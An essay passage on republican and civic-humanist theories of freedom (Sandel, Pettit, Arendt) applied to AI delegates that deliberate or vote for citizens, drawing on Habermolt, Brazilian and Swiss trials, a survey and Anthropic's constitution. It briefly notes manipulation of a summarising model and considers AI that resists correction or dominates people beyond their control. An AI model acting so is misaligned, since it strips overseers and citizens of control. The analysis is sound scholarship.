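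Sandel added a long epilogue on capitalism and democracy since the 1990s to the 2022 edition of *Democracy's Discontent*. He also dropped the half of the original that dealt with constitutional law, as *Michael Sandel*, an unfriendly review in the Washington Free Beacon, points out. The argument therefore relies more on his discussion of economic power, where he is closest to Pettit.

Much of Sandel's criticism of liberalism depends on the claim that liberals picture people as "unencumbered selves", bound only by ties they have chosen. Rosen argues in *Liberalism, Republicanism and the Public Philosophy of American Democracy* that this misreads Rawls. When Rawls writes that the self is prior to its ends, he means that people can compare different futures and decide which desires to develop. They make these choices in light of the desires they already have, so they don't need to set aside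 all their attachments first. Rosen seems right about Rawls, but the case for self-rule still holds, because a person can have all the attachments Sandel describes and still have no say in what happens to her town.

### Forming citizens

If self-government requires certain habits and virtues, a republic can't be indifferent to whether its citizens have them. Sandel calls the public effort to cultivate them formative politics. It includes civic education, but he is just as interested in workplaces, schools and neighbourhoods, which shape people whether or not anyone intends them to.

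*In Search of a Public Philosophy* (Sandel, 1997) openly discusses the danger of a government taking an interest in its citizens' characters. Republicans who thought only some people could acquire the virtues of a citizen used this belief to exclude women, slaves and the poor. Those who opened citizenship to everyone had to cultivate these virtues in a much larger and more varied public, and were more tempted to use force. Jean-Jacques Rousseau wanted a lawgiver who would change human nature. Benjamin Rush, who signed the Declaration of Independence, hoped to turn men into "republican machines".

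Sandel objects to Rousseau's assumption that the common good is single and beyond dispute, so that anyone who disagrees must be corrupt. He prefers the America that Alexis de Tocqueville described in the 1830s, where townships, churches and schools drew people into public affairs by persuasion and habit. Because there were many such institutions and they pulled in different directions, none could give everyone the same character. Sandel still calls forming citizens' character "risky politics, a politics without guarantees", because a bad community may form bad characters.

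Tocqueville's townships are a weaker example than Sandel needs. They could be gentle partly because so many adults had no vote in them, and Sandel himself says that forming citizens becomes harder as more people are admitted. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron makes a related objection, that Sandel never takes seriously the French writer Benjamin Constant's argument of 1819. Constant held that the ancients had found liberty in sharing collective power, while people in large commercial societies find it mainly in private independence. Aronovitch (2000), in *From Communitarianism to Republicanism*, endorses Waldron's objection. Sandel responds to the problem of size by saying that people today must govern themselves in several places at once, from the neighbourhood to the world, and learn to live with divided loyalties. Aronovitch regards this as a concession to Waldron, since governing in this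 way requires virtues quite unlike those of the small republic.

### Does liberty need participation or include it?

Sandel's definition of republican liberty can be read in two ways. On page 26 of the 1996 book he describes liberty as "a consequence of self-government". Pettit could say the same, meaning that people are free as a result of governing themselves. But in the same passage Sandel calls liberty "internally connected to self-government" and says that he is free insofar as he takes part in his community's decisions. On this wording, taking part is part of what freedom is, as talking is part of having a conversation, so nobody could be fully free without it.

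Sandel distinguishes a modest version of republicanism from a strong one. On the modest version, even people who only want to pursue private ends need their community to stay free, and it will stay free only if they are willing to put the common good first when it matters. A review in Books in Canada traces this version to Machiavelli. On the strong version, which comes from Aristotle, human beings are political by nature, so deliberating about the common good is part of being free.

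The strong version claims both that a people without a share in ruling is to that extent unfree and that taking part in politics makes people's lives better. Someone could accept the first claim and doubt the second. Politics might also be fulfilling without making a person free, as it might be for a lifelong party organiser in a one-party state.

The main argument of *Democracy's Discontent* needs only the modest version. Sandel concludes that the procedural republic cannot secure the liberty it promises because it cannot inspire the civic engagement that liberty requires. Pettit could agree with this argument, since it treats engagement as a means to liberty.

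In *Reworking Sandel's Republicanism*, Pettit (1998) shares Sandel's dissatisfaction with a liberalism in which all that matters is whether people are left alone, but he wants to replace the idea of freedom on which Sandel bases his republicanism with freedom from domination. The state could then encourage civic virtue without claiming that a life of active citizenship is the best one. Pettit can find a good deal of support in Sandel's own history. Jefferson, who complained that dependence "begets subservience and venality", and Brandeis, who feared the power of the trusts, were both worried about domination.

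Pettit's essay also appeared in *Debating Democracy's Discontent* (1998), where Sandel replied to his critics. Sandel sided with the strong version and argued against Pettit that the modest version is unstable. Citizens who believe that participation is only a means will ask whether their own share of it is worth the trouble. In a city of a million voters, one person who spends an evening at a meeting protects almost nobody, so she may reasonably stay at home. Sandel argues that such calculations will wear away people's willingness to make sacrifices for self-government unless they think it matters in itself.

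This is a difficulty for Pettit, whose reply would have to rely on people watching over the causes they already care about. But it doesn't establish Sandel's claim that participation is good in itself. It shows only that a republic lasts longer if its citizens *believe* this, which is an instrumental reason for encouraging the belief.

Sandel's better support for the strong claim is the discontent he started from. Americans gained rights and entitlements for decades and still felt less free, he argues, because they had lost control of the forces that governed their lives. That feeling would be hard to explain if freedom were only a matter of having choices. Pettit's explanation is that they had come under the uncontrolled power of large companies and distant officials. Testing the two explanations would require asking whether people whom nobody dominates, but who have no part in governing,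 lack any freedom. Sandel would say they do. His American history can't settle the question, because Americans lost self-government and protection from domination at the same time.

Liberals have also criticised Sandel. Dagger (1999), in *The Sandelian Republic and the Encumbered Self*, warns that Sandel relies on liberal principles, such as tolerance, while treating liberalism as an enemy. In his reply, *Liberalism and Republicanism* (1999), Sandel grants that the two traditions need not conflict in general, because rights stop a majority from oppressing a minority and civic virtue stops people from abusing their rights. He therefore defends the strong version without proposing to give up individual rights.

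### Distinctness and the common good

Arendt and Sandel both reject Rousseau's wish for citizens with a single will. Sandel praises institutions that "both separate and relate" people, which is very close to Arendt's comparison of the public world to a table that brings those around it together and keeps them apart. They disagree about what citizens come together in public to do.

Suppose a town holds a hearing on closing its library, and a retired bus driver speaks against the closure. Arendt would value his speech because he began something in front of his equals and they saw who he was, even if he persuaded nobody. Sandel would ask whether he and his neighbours had reasoned together about what the town owes its readers, and whether doing so had made them better at it. An eloquent speaker who cared only about his reputation would trouble Sandel much more than Arendt, who thought that the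 wish to excel in public had made Greek politics great.

Sandel values citizens' character and their bond with a particular community, which exists before they meet to deliberate. Arendt distrusted moral feeling in politics. She thought compassion had helped turn the French Revolution towards terror, because people moved by suffering become impatient with talk. In her account, citizens are connected by the world they share and the promises they make to one another, so she has no programme for improving them. She also counted the freedom to stay out of politics among the important liberties. Sandel wants moral and religious convictions and the organisation of the economy at the centre of public debate, while Arendt would have kept much of this out of it.

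### A label from Renaissance Florence

Neither Arendt nor Sandel chose the name "civic humanist". It began as a historian's term, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civic Humanism*. Hans Baron first used it in German in 1925 and made it famous with a 1955 book about Florence around 1400. He argued that scholars there, threatened by the rulers of Milan, had combined the new learning with a defence of republican liberty and the active life. J. G. A. Pocock extended this account in 1975 and made it more Aristotelian.

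Historians dispute even the original use of the term "civic humanism". Coluccio Salutati, a chancellor of Florence and one of Baron's heroes, defended Julius Caesar's rule, and Aurelio Lippo Brandolini wrote a dialogue in which the king of Hungary soundly defeats a Florentine merchant's arguments for republics. Skinner reads the Florentines as valuing self-government instrumentally, which would put the first civic humanists on Pettit's side of the argument.

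In present-day philosophy, civic humanism usually means the view that people fulfil their nature by taking part in politics. Arendt doubted that human beings have a nature in the sense that other things do. She also located politics in the space between people, whereas Aristotle located it in the nature of each person. Sandel comes closer to civic humanism, at least in his reply to Pettit, but he calls his position republican. Rosen notes that Sandel is uncomfortable with "communitarian", the label critics more often gave him.

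## What can AI already do for citizens, and what do its makers' rules say about refusing?

Arendt thought that an agent could look after citizens' interests but could not represent their opinions, because people form opinions by arguing with others. Researchers have since built AI delegates that state opinions for people who are absent. The trials are small, and none shows how often a delegate's stated opinion matches the one its owner would have given after thinking the question through.

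### Sending an agent to deliberate

Habermolt is a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. *Habermolt*, a May 2026 paper by the site's designers, reports that the site had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions.

A new user chats with her agent, which asks about her values and saves what it learns in a text file that serves as its memory of her. She decides how often it looks for new deliberations. If it judges that it knows her well enough to join one, it writes two to four sentences giving her view without consulting her. She can also send it to a particular deliberation, in which case it first interviews her on the topic.

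The agents then look for a position the group can share. Any agent may propose a statement, and every agent ranks all the proposals by how well they fit its user's values. The site picks the winner with a voting rule that compares each statement with every other. Users can edit their agent's memory, opinion or ranking at any time, and the site recalculates the result.

The designers measured how similar the opinions in the same deliberation were to each other, since agents that draw on what they know about different people should write different things. They did not measure how often an agent's opinion matched its user's. On a scale where identical texts score 1, opinions written from memory alone had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety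 governance is", although nearly all of those agents had substantial memories of their users.

Agents with longer memories of their users wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more alike. Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, probably on a wider range of models, were just as uniform. The most likely explanation is that a language model has a default answer to such questions and gives it regardless of the user. The comparison is rough, though, because only 33 opinions followed an interview, and people who complete an interview may already have more distinctive views.

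Users' complaints are more direct evidence, but users told their agents what was wrong with an opinion in only a dozen exchanges. Several thought the agent had overstated their view, and one had it call AI "supporting" infrastructure instead of "essential". Others said the agent had left out another view they held. One could not understand the opinion and asked for a simpler one. The overstatement may come partly from the agents' instructions, which require a clear claim in the first sentence and forbid "however" and other hedges. The instructions allow an agent to say that its user has no clear position, but make it hard to say that she half agrees.

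Asking for a rewrite didn't always work either. One user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The new draft included a concession on this point but was still an argument for a world government, and the user gave up.

Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only 8 had ever revised one, although the site sends a weekly email that links to an action likely to misrepresent the user. The other 83 may have been content with what their agents wrote, or they may never have checked it. A correction changes only what the agent does next. Opinions it has already submitted elsewhere stay as they were, so the owner of a busy agent has more to find and fix by hand.

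The designers also compared ten ways of producing group statements across ten deliberations. Two AI models judged how well each statement represented the participants and how easily a policymaker could act on it. The site's own method did best on representation, but the judges gave its statements only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for usability. A score of 2 means that a statement gives a direction but doesn't specify who should do what. Telling a model to write something specific produced more usable statements, but one judge rated them much better than a standard summary at representing participants, and the other rated them much worse. The judges disagreed so much that their representation scores are weak evidence, and no users judged the statements.

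Deliberation is also supposed to change people's minds by exposing them to other people's reasons. On Habermolt, the agents do most of the deliberating while their users are away. A user might still learn something by reading the winning statement, but the designers acknowledge that they can't yet tell from the platform whether this happens.

### Predicting a citizen's choices

A better measure of accuracy comes from Brazil. In a 2024 article, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo tested an idea that Hidalgo had introduced in 2018. The article is the basis for the first chapter of Jairo Gudiño-Rosero's October 2026 thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*. During the 2022 presidential election, volunteers used a website to choose between pairs of policy proposals. The 67 proposals came from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro, and 267 people made 8,719 choices.

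The researchers further trained six language models on the choices of half the participants, along with details such as each person's age, sex, education, location and political leaning. They then gave the models the same kinds of details about the other half and had them predict which proposals these people had chosen. The best model, Llama 2, was right 76.68 percent of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 70.4 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

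They also compared the models with a simple rule that assumes people on the left always prefer Lula's proposals and conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's. The models beat the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. When both proposals came from the same candidate, so that the rule could not predict a choice, the models predicted between 65 and 77 percent of choices correctly.

The models in this test were given a description of each person, such as a left-leaning graduate of 26 in Rio de Janeiro, but none of her choices, so they predicted what such people prefer. A proxy with access to years of her conversations might do much better, and so might a current model, since all six tested are several generations old. But an error rate of almost one in four would be far too high for PROXY, the case in which an AI votes on a citizen's behalf on all local ballots. If the same rate held there, the AI would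 vote against her wishes on about five measures out of twenty.

All six models predicted liberals better than conservatives or centrists, and people with a college education better than people without one. Some predictions also changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals. If a whole electorate relied on such proxies, the errors would not cancel out, because the proxies would misrepresent conservatives and people without degrees more often.

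The models were more useful for estimating what the group preferred. The choices of a random 5 percent of participants explained about 30 percent of the variation in how popular the proposals were with everyone. Adding the models' predictions for some of the other participants raised this to about 75 percent. A government could use such estimates to learn what its citizens think. But an estimate of the total can be good even when many of the individual predictions behind it are wrong, so it doesn't ensure that a person's proxy votes as they would. The researchers concluded that language models were not ready for a full system of this kind.

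In a later part of the thesis, Gudiño-Rosero and two co-authors built agents for Swiss lawmakers from their speeches and votes between 2003 and 2023. Through a mediating model, agents from the same party worked out joint statements on proposals that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. The agents then rated how well each joint statement and the party's real press release represented their lawmakers. The joint statement covered more of the groups within the party than the press release did on 10 of 12 proposals for the Social Democrats, but on only 3 of 7 for the small Evangelical People's Party.

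The lawmakers didn't rate anything themselves, so the trial's findings depend on how closely the agents resemble them. To check this, the researchers compared the agents' ratings of the press releases with ratings based on what the same lawmakers had said in parliament about the same proposals. The correlation was 0.68 for the Social Democrats but only 0.22 for the right-wing Swiss People's Party. As in Brazil, the models did worse with conservatives. The trial also can't show whether an AI could decide how to vote, because the researchers gave each agent its lawmaker's recorded vote and had it supply the reasons.

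An AI delegate that reads other people's contributions is also open to manipulation. Human assemblies have manipulators too, but people don't usually mistake a sentence in a speech for an instruction, as a model can. The thesis simulates participants who word their contributions to steer the model that summarises the debate, for example by making it play down an opposing view. How well this works depends on how opinion is divided and on the style of the attack.

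### What people say they would leave to AI

In the ninth round of its Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit that works on public input into AI, asked 1,103 people in 69 countries whether they want such delegates. Some questions went to slightly fewer people.

CIP asked people how they would most like their community to make decisions. Only 3.7 percent wanted an AI to decide for them, while 49.7 percent wanted to decide themselves after an AI had helped them understand the issues. Having another person decide was nearly as unpopular, at 8.4 percent, so people seem to object to anyone else deciding, whether human or machine. Respondents were more open to having an AI speak for them, with 30.6 percent comfortable with one that generated their arguments and 26.6 percent with one that represented them. Only 9.5 percent, however, would send one to a meeting in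 their place.

CIP also asked about decisions that affect other people, and told respondents to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even so, 70.6 percent said that it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8 percent that it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. The supposition is meant to remove the most obvious objection, but the figures don't show which objection remains. One popular explanation was that humans should decide because they are the ones affected, which an instrumental republican and a civic humanist could both accept. Some respondents may also not have accepted the supposition, as often happens with thought experiments.

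Help was much more popular than replacement. 77.2 percent of respondents said they would be more likely to take part if an AI sent them a personal report on how a community decision would affect their household. But people often don't do what they say they would in a survey. There also seems to be an obstacle that such a report would not address, since 48.7 percent said that one of the main things holding them back was that their view would not change anything.

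The survey is also not a representative poll, as CIP warns. CIP recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays them to answer surveys, and 67 percent were under 35. Such a group is probably more at ease with AI than the general public, so the low support for letting AI decide is stronger evidence of public opinion than the high support for AI help.

Answers also vary greatly with the question. In CIP's survey, 36.6 percent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives, about ten times the share who wanted an AI to decide. The thesis cites a 2019 survey in eight European countries in which a quarter of respondents favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. Such support can be low in elections. In Tama City, a suburb of Tokyo, a candidate who promised an AI mayor received 4,013 votes in 2018, and an AI mayor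 campaign in 2022 received 516.

None of this settles whether an AI should refuse. People who would never send a proxy to a meeting won't ask for one, so a refusal affects only the minority who would. The majority's wishes count for more when a decision is made for everybody. A juror who lets an AI decide the verdict imposes the AI's decision on a defendant who, judging by these figures, would probably object.

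### What Anthropic tells Claude about power and reliance

The rules that AI companies train their models to follow also influence what people can delegate to AI. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its model Claude, and Anthropic uses the text in training. The web edition's wording differs slightly from the January 2026 text. Anthropic warns that training is difficult and that Claude may not always behave as the document describes.

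Anthropic mostly prefers judgement to fixed rules. It gives Claude a short list of things it must never do, and the one closest to politics is helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society. Helping with a planning comment or a local ballot clearly does not fall under this ban. For anything not on the list, Claude has to weigh the benefits of helping against the possible harm.

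Anthropic singles out harm to the structures that support public debate, collective decisions and self-government. Its main worry is concentrated power. In the past, anyone who tried to take power illegitimately needed soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens to cooperate, and could fail if enough of them refused. AI could do their work instead. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" needed to take power this way, and to refuse to help, even if Anthropic asks.

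Claude should judge whether power is legitimate by asking whether someone gained it fairly, whether elections, courts or a free press can check it, and whether its holder acts openly. Claude may also give weight to checks on power that the law does not require. This part of the constitution is the closest to Pettit, because it treats unchecked power as a danger in itself. But Anthropic also cares how people gained their power, and it counts building better products as a fair way to do so. A company could come to run millions of voting proxies this way, and Pettit would ask only whether the voters controlled it.

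Anthropic also wants Claude to protect people's ability to think for themselves. Claude talks to so many people that even a slight push towards its own views could make a whole society's opinions more alike. It should therefore offer balanced information on political questions, keep its opinions on contested issues to itself by default, and help users to reason. Relying on an AI for information can be healthy if people have good grounds to trust it, as they might trust a doctor or an encyclopedia. Anthropic's concern is partly for users and partly for the quality of public debate, which also matters to people who never use Claude.

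More generally, relying on Claude is acceptable if the user would approve of it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, in which case Claude should just write it. But if she has said she wants to get better at programming, Claude should take that into account. Anthropic wants Claude to care about people's long-term flourishing, largely as they see it, without imposing its own idea of what is good for them.

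This makes it hard to find a civic humanist reason for refusal in the constitution. Anthropic names self-government as something to protect, but its passages on society and reliance do not describe taking part in it as good for the citizen. A user who has thought about politics and decided it bores her would, on reflection, approve of relying on Claude. Claude could tell her what she might be missing, but it would need another reason to refuse.

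When Claude declines, Anthropic wants it to say so, though it need not give its reasons. Claude must not hand over poor work and imply that this is its best. It should preferably raise its doubts before starting, because a half-finished task can do more harm than one that is finished or never begun. Anthropic also holds that needless refusal has real downsides. The mistakes it lists include citing very unlikely harms, lecturing people who did not ask for moral advice, and condescending to them about their ability to make their own decisions.

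### The four cases under these rules

Advice is the easiest case. Claude should explain the ballot measure accurately, give the best arguments on each side and compare them with the voter's stated views. If she asks how it would vote on a contested issue such as abortion, it should normally decline to say, both to be fair to people of all political persuasions and because it influences so many voters at once. The constitution is less clear about whether Claude may offer a view on a routine measure about drainage. A business that builds a product on Claude can change some of these defaults, so a voter may get a different answer from another app.

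The constitution favours helping in VOICE, where a resident wants a planning comment in her own name. Anthropic does not regard a persuasive text written on request as a lie by Claude, even if Claude would not argue that way itself. The passages on reliance don't require the resident to do her own writing. The constitution doesn't discuss the officials who have to answer hundreds of such letters, but Anthropic does ask Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same request and to treat its answer as a policy for all of them. Routinely turning small complaints into forty pages might do harm, even though one long letter does not. Claude would therefore have grounds to write a shorter letter and tell the resident why, but hardly to refuse.

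Anthropic wants Claude to avoid helping with deception, such as a campaigner's attempt to mislead a council with two hundred letters from invented residents. Anthropic is also tightening the rules for its customers. According to Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal*, a revised usage policy that takes effect on 12 November 2026 brings together its rules on deceptive political and commercial operations and bans bots that pose as humans. The company had found a French advertising firm using Claude to write or rewrite at least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites.

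PROXY is much harder to settle. The passages on power and political topics do not mention an AI that votes for a citizen. One reason to help is that the citizen is choosing what to do with her own vote, and she may well approve of the arrangement on reflection. Another is that a single proxy gives nobody much power. But Claude should again consider everyone who might ask, and if millions of people did, one company's model would be casting a large share of the votes. Anthropic's concerns about unchecked power and about people's opinions becoming more alike would then both apply. Claude could reasonably refuse on those grounds, or agree if the citizen confirms each vote. Where the law requires voters to cast their own ballots, respect for the law would give Claude a simpler reason to refuse.

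In OFFICE, a juror or councillor lets an AI decide the matter in front of them, which affects somebody else's life. Anthropic tells Claude to respect users' decisions about "things within their own life and purview". A defendant's guilt is not part of the juror's own life, and the court gave the decision to the juror personally. Claude should also give weight to the justice system and to the interests of people outside the conversation. These are reasons for Claude not to give a verdict, though the constitution's passages on harm and power do not say so outright. Those passages leave Claude free to explain a legal term, if the court permits it, or to set out a planning application for a councillor.

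The usage policy has a firmer rule for some decisions about other people. Clubic reports that when Claude makes recommendations that affect a person's health or finances, a qualified human must be able to review them, and the person must know that an AI was involved. This protects people from decisions nobody can check, but a councillor could still approve every recommendation unread, because the rule requires only that someone be able to review it.

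## Does freedom from domination give an AI reason to refuse?

Delegating a vote does not in itself put a citizen in anyone's power. When Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard, he holds it on her terms, and an AI could hold a vote in the same way. An instrumental republican who objects to PROXY, the case in which an AI votes for its owner, must show that somebody other than the citizen controls the vote.

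To keep control, a citizen must be able to instruct her proxy, find out what it has done and dismiss it, though she need not do any of this often. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, recalls Pettit's example of a rider who lets a horse go where it pleases. The horse is not free, because the rider could pull on the reins at any moment. The example also shows that a rider can control a horse without steering it, so a citizen could leave her proxy alone for months and still be in charge. But the rider must notice where the horse is going, and few Habermolt users ever corrected their agents.

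### Who else could control the vote?

The developer is the most likely rival, since it can change the model overnight without telling its customers how. Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, argues that the companies that build and deploy AI hold uncontrolled power over the people it affects. The companies make the important decisions, their systems are often too opaque for anyone to hold the companies to account, and users have few legal or economic means of challenging them. Maas doubts that more explainable systems or voluntary consultation of users by developers would solve this. A citizen who can read a full report on her proxy still needs somebody with the power to act on it, such as an auditor who can block an update.

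People may also adapt to such power before anyone uses it. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) describes a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window because targeted advertisements might otherwise spoil the surprise. A voter might similarly avoid telling her proxy what she thinks of the company that runs it, and the proxy would then vote with incomplete information about her views. Hamilton also doubts that national regulators can keep up with companies that work across borders and change their products quickly, which makes the auditor a less reliable safeguard than it sounds.

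For Pettit, an agent has a power only if it knows that it does, so not every fault in a model amounts to domination. If a model is slightly biased against one party and nobody at the company has noticed, the company serves voters badly but does not dominate them. Once its engineers find the bias and can keep or remove it as they please, the company has a power it lacked before, even if it decides to remove the bias.

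A government would be a worse owner of the proxies than a company, because it could adjust the votes in elections, which are one of the main ways citizens control it.

The AI itself might also be a source of domination. Hamilton reports a 2022 argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms cannot dominate anyone because they have no will. That is plausible for a formula that calculates a tax bill. But Pettit counts as an agent any system that reliably pursues a goal in changing circumstances, guided by its representation of them. He has people, companies and states in mind, but an AI proxy that researches ballot measures and plans how to promote its owner's aims might qualify too. If it could also resist correction, it might dominate its owner even if nobody at the company wanted it to.

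Finally, she has to be able to take the task back. A cancel button gives her the right to do so, but after ten years without reading a ballot she may no longer know what the county commissioners do. The company may also have the only record of her political views, so she would have to start again if she left. These obstacles give the company some of the power that a husband has over a wife who may divorce him but has no income of her own. A rule that let her move the proxy's memory to another supplier would reduce that power.

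### Does the delegate respond to her or resemble her?

In a 2010 article on representation, Pettit distinguished responsive representatives from indicative ones. Responsive representatives, such as a lawyer taking instructions, act as they do because of what the people they represent want, so they change course when those people change their minds. Indicative representatives are similar enough to the people they represent that their decisions are evidence of what those people would have decided. The members of a citizens' assembly drawn by lot are indicative because they are a fair sample of the public, though they take instructions from nobody.

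Digital twins have so far been better at matching people's views than at responding when those views change. The models in the Brazilian trial would have made the same prediction about a person whatever she had decided that morning. Suppose an improved twin has matched 99 percent of a citizen's past votes, and she then changes her mind about rent control after a friend's eviction. A responsive delegate would change its vote once she told it. A twin that relied only on her past votes would keep voting as she used to, and she might be less likely to check it because it had been so accurate.

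Even perfectly accurate predictions therefore wouldn't give her control. If the company can alter the twin and she can't, she gets the votes she wants only as long as the company leaves it alone.

An AI delegate that updates itself every week from conversations with its owner responds to her, though slowly. Schneier and Sanders would have the delegate ask her in unclear cases, but the delegate would decide which cases were clear, and her record might look clearest on a question where she had changed her mind. A safer design would let her list the subjects on which it must always ask.

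For some purposes, a digital twin only needs to answer roughly as the resident would. A council could use twins to estimate what residents think of a new bus route, much as it would use an opinion poll, and residents could still object to the route. An AI would have no republican reason to refuse to help with the estimate, but it would have one if the council asked it to enter the twins' answers as the residents' votes.

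### Why other people have a stake

One badly controlled vote does little harm, because a single vote rarely decides anything, so the stronger republican argument is about what happens when many people delegate.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) suggest that states serve their citizens partly because of elections, but perhaps even more because they need people to pay taxes, do the work, staff the offices and fight. A government that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights, even if its ministers would rather not. Officials can use their discretion, police officers can refuse orders, and even a dictator needs people to staff his security services. If AI did all this work, and taxes on AI profits funded the state, a government would lose much less by ignoring its citizens.

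Their best historical comparison is with rentier states, which rely largely on income such as oil revenue and less on taxing their people. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and have less reason to listen to anybody else. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway is oil-rich and remains democratic, probably because its democracy came first. Other democracies might survive AI for the same reason. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its ministries and courts, whereas a state with sufficiently capable AI would not need its citizens for that work.

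Kulveit and colleagues describe a country where politicians formally make the decisions but rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Crime is low, public services work well and people might still vote. But citizens can no longer follow the reasons for what the government does, and an AI-run security service can stop a protest before it starts.

This argument applies more directly to OFFICE, where a juror or councillor lets an AI decide, than to PROXY. A citizen with a voting proxy still pays her taxes and can still refuse to fight, so the state needs her as much as before. But when a juror simply delivers a model's verdict, there is one fewer person who might refuse to cooperate. In 1670, a London jury refused to convict the Quaker William Penn of unlawful assembly, even though the court locked the jurors up without food. If jurors all relied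 on the same model, a government would only have to influence that model to get the verdicts it wanted.

PROXY becomes more dangerous as it spreads, for a different reason. Pettit argues that a people able to control its government could not also persecute individuals, because citizens have no ready-made way of acting together to do so. He contrasts them with a local council, which can make a new plan for whatever situation comes up. If one company's model cast two million votes, the company could, like the council, plan for all of them at once and use them against whomever it chose, so Pettit's argument would not apply to it.

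Someone who studied every ballot herself and never used an AI proxy would still live under a government that the company behind the proxies had helped to choose. An AI that refuses for this reason is protecting her as well as the user, so its refusal isn't paternalistic.

Yet Kulveit and colleagues also list AI delegates among possible remedies. These delegates would argue faithfully for people's interests and keep up with institutions that have become too fast for humans. If a ministry produces a thousand pages of machine-written regulations a week, citizens without delegates may have no way to contest them. An AI that refused to act for citizens while other AIs acted for the ministry would leave those citizens weaker. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment, so they suggest delegates as an idea to research and don't claim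 to have shown that delegates would work.

### How much protection do watchful citizens provide?

The effect of delegation depends on what replaces the citizens, as an invented example shows. Suppose that officials in a town abuse their power, perhaps by steering a contract to a friend, while 100 citizens are paying attention. Each citizen has a 2 percent chance of noticing, independently of the others. The chance that they all miss it is 0.98^100, or about 13 percent, so the chance that at least one notices is about 87 percent. If only 10 citizens are paying attention, that chance falls to about 18 percent.

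When one of the 100 citizens stops paying attention, the chance of detection falls by about 0.3 percentage points, and she may reasonably think that she has better things to do. But if 90 people reason in the same way, the chance falls by 68 points. A widely used AI will probably give the same answer to everyone who makes the same request, so the loss it has to consider is much closer to 68 points than to 0.3.

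Now suppose that everyone relies on one AI, which notices 60 percent of abuses. The chance of detection is 60 percent however many people use it, because they all miss whatever it misses. The town was safer with its 100 citizens than with this AI, but it would be safer still with an AI that notices 95 percent of abuses.

| Who is watching (invented figures) | Chance that the abuse comes to light |
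|---|---|
| 100 citizens | 87% |
| 10 citizens | 18% |
| One AI that notices 60% of abuses | 60% |
| The same AI and 100 citizens | 95% |
| One AI that notices 95% of abuses | 95% |
| The better AI and 100 citizens | 99% |

So if detection were all that mattered, an AI could have reason to accept the task rather than refuse it. If the better AI refused in order to preserve civic vigilance, 13 percent of abuses would go undetected instead of 5 percent. In a town that started with only 10 attentive citizens, which may be the more realistic assumption, even the weaker AI would greatly improve detection.

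The table also shows that the weaker AI does as well alongside 100 citizens as the better one does alone. This is a reason to prefer tools that help people keep watch to tools that let them stop, but only if people keep watching once they have the tool. The combined figures also hold only if the AI and the citizens make unrelated mistakes, which is less likely if the citizens get their news from the AI.

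Using several AIs would help if they failed on different cases. Three independent systems that each caught 60 percent of abuses would together catch 94 percent. But the opinions on Habermolt were uniform even though they probably came from several different models, which gives some reason to doubt that different AIs would fail on different cases.

### Is detection enough?

Pettit could accept every figure in the table and still object to relying on the better AI. Stopping an abuse takes more than noticing it, and the 100 citizens can complain to the newspaper, go to court or vote the officials out. If the AI's reports go only to its owner, the owner decides which abuses become public and gains power over both the officials and the town. If the owner is honest and publishes everything, Pettit would say that the residents have little reason to expect harm but are still in the owner's power.

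Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, makes this argument about superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people at almost everything. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if we were lucky such machines might keep us as pets. Sparrow argues that making the machine friendly, as many people who worry about superintelligence hope to do, would still leave us in the position of a kind owner's pet. Even a machine that consulted us and carried out our wishes would leave us unfree if we couldn't stop it. People can, as a last resort, overthrow their government, but they could not overthrow a superintelligence able to defeat any attempt to limit its power.

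Sparrow considers the possibility of a machine that could never want to harm us. Such a machine might preserve our freedom, but he doubts anyone could build one. He also points out that fixing its goals forever would make permanent any mistake about what our interests are. He concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, we have strong reason to halt the research that might produce it.

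Luck responds by applying Sparrow's argument to God, whom many philosophers conceive of as all-powerful and perfectly good, and whom nobody could remove. If the argument works, it should also show that people who value freedom ought to hope that God does not exist. Luck expects many readers to find this hard to accept, and suggests they give up the assumption that we want as much freedom as possible. Perhaps we should want only as much as would still let somebody stop us from doing something terrible.

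Luck imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. A friendly AI that prevents this dominates humanity, but the result is better than if it had done nothing. Parents also dominate their children to some extent, and Luck cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus's argument that removing this power altogether would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. Luck grants that adults are not children, and isn't confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate anybody.

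A republican could accept the conclusion about God. Even if Luck is right, the argument shows that domination is sometimes worth having, not that it leaves people free. Its best example is preventing mass murder, which a proxy voting on the drainage budget doesn't do. We also need some way to tell whether a powerful agent is the right kind. If citizens can test it and remove it when it fails, it no longer dominates them, and Luck's defence is unnecessary. If they can't remove it, they have to trust it, and a mistake would be very hard to correct.

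Sparrow's argument doesn't apply to an ordinary monitoring system that the town can switch off, but it begins to apply if the town depends on the system so heavily that nobody dares to switch it off. The town could reduce that risk by publishing every alert and keeping enough people who can read the accounts. Citizens would then keep control while the AI watched for problems, and on Pettit's view that control is what makes them free.

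### When governments rely on AI

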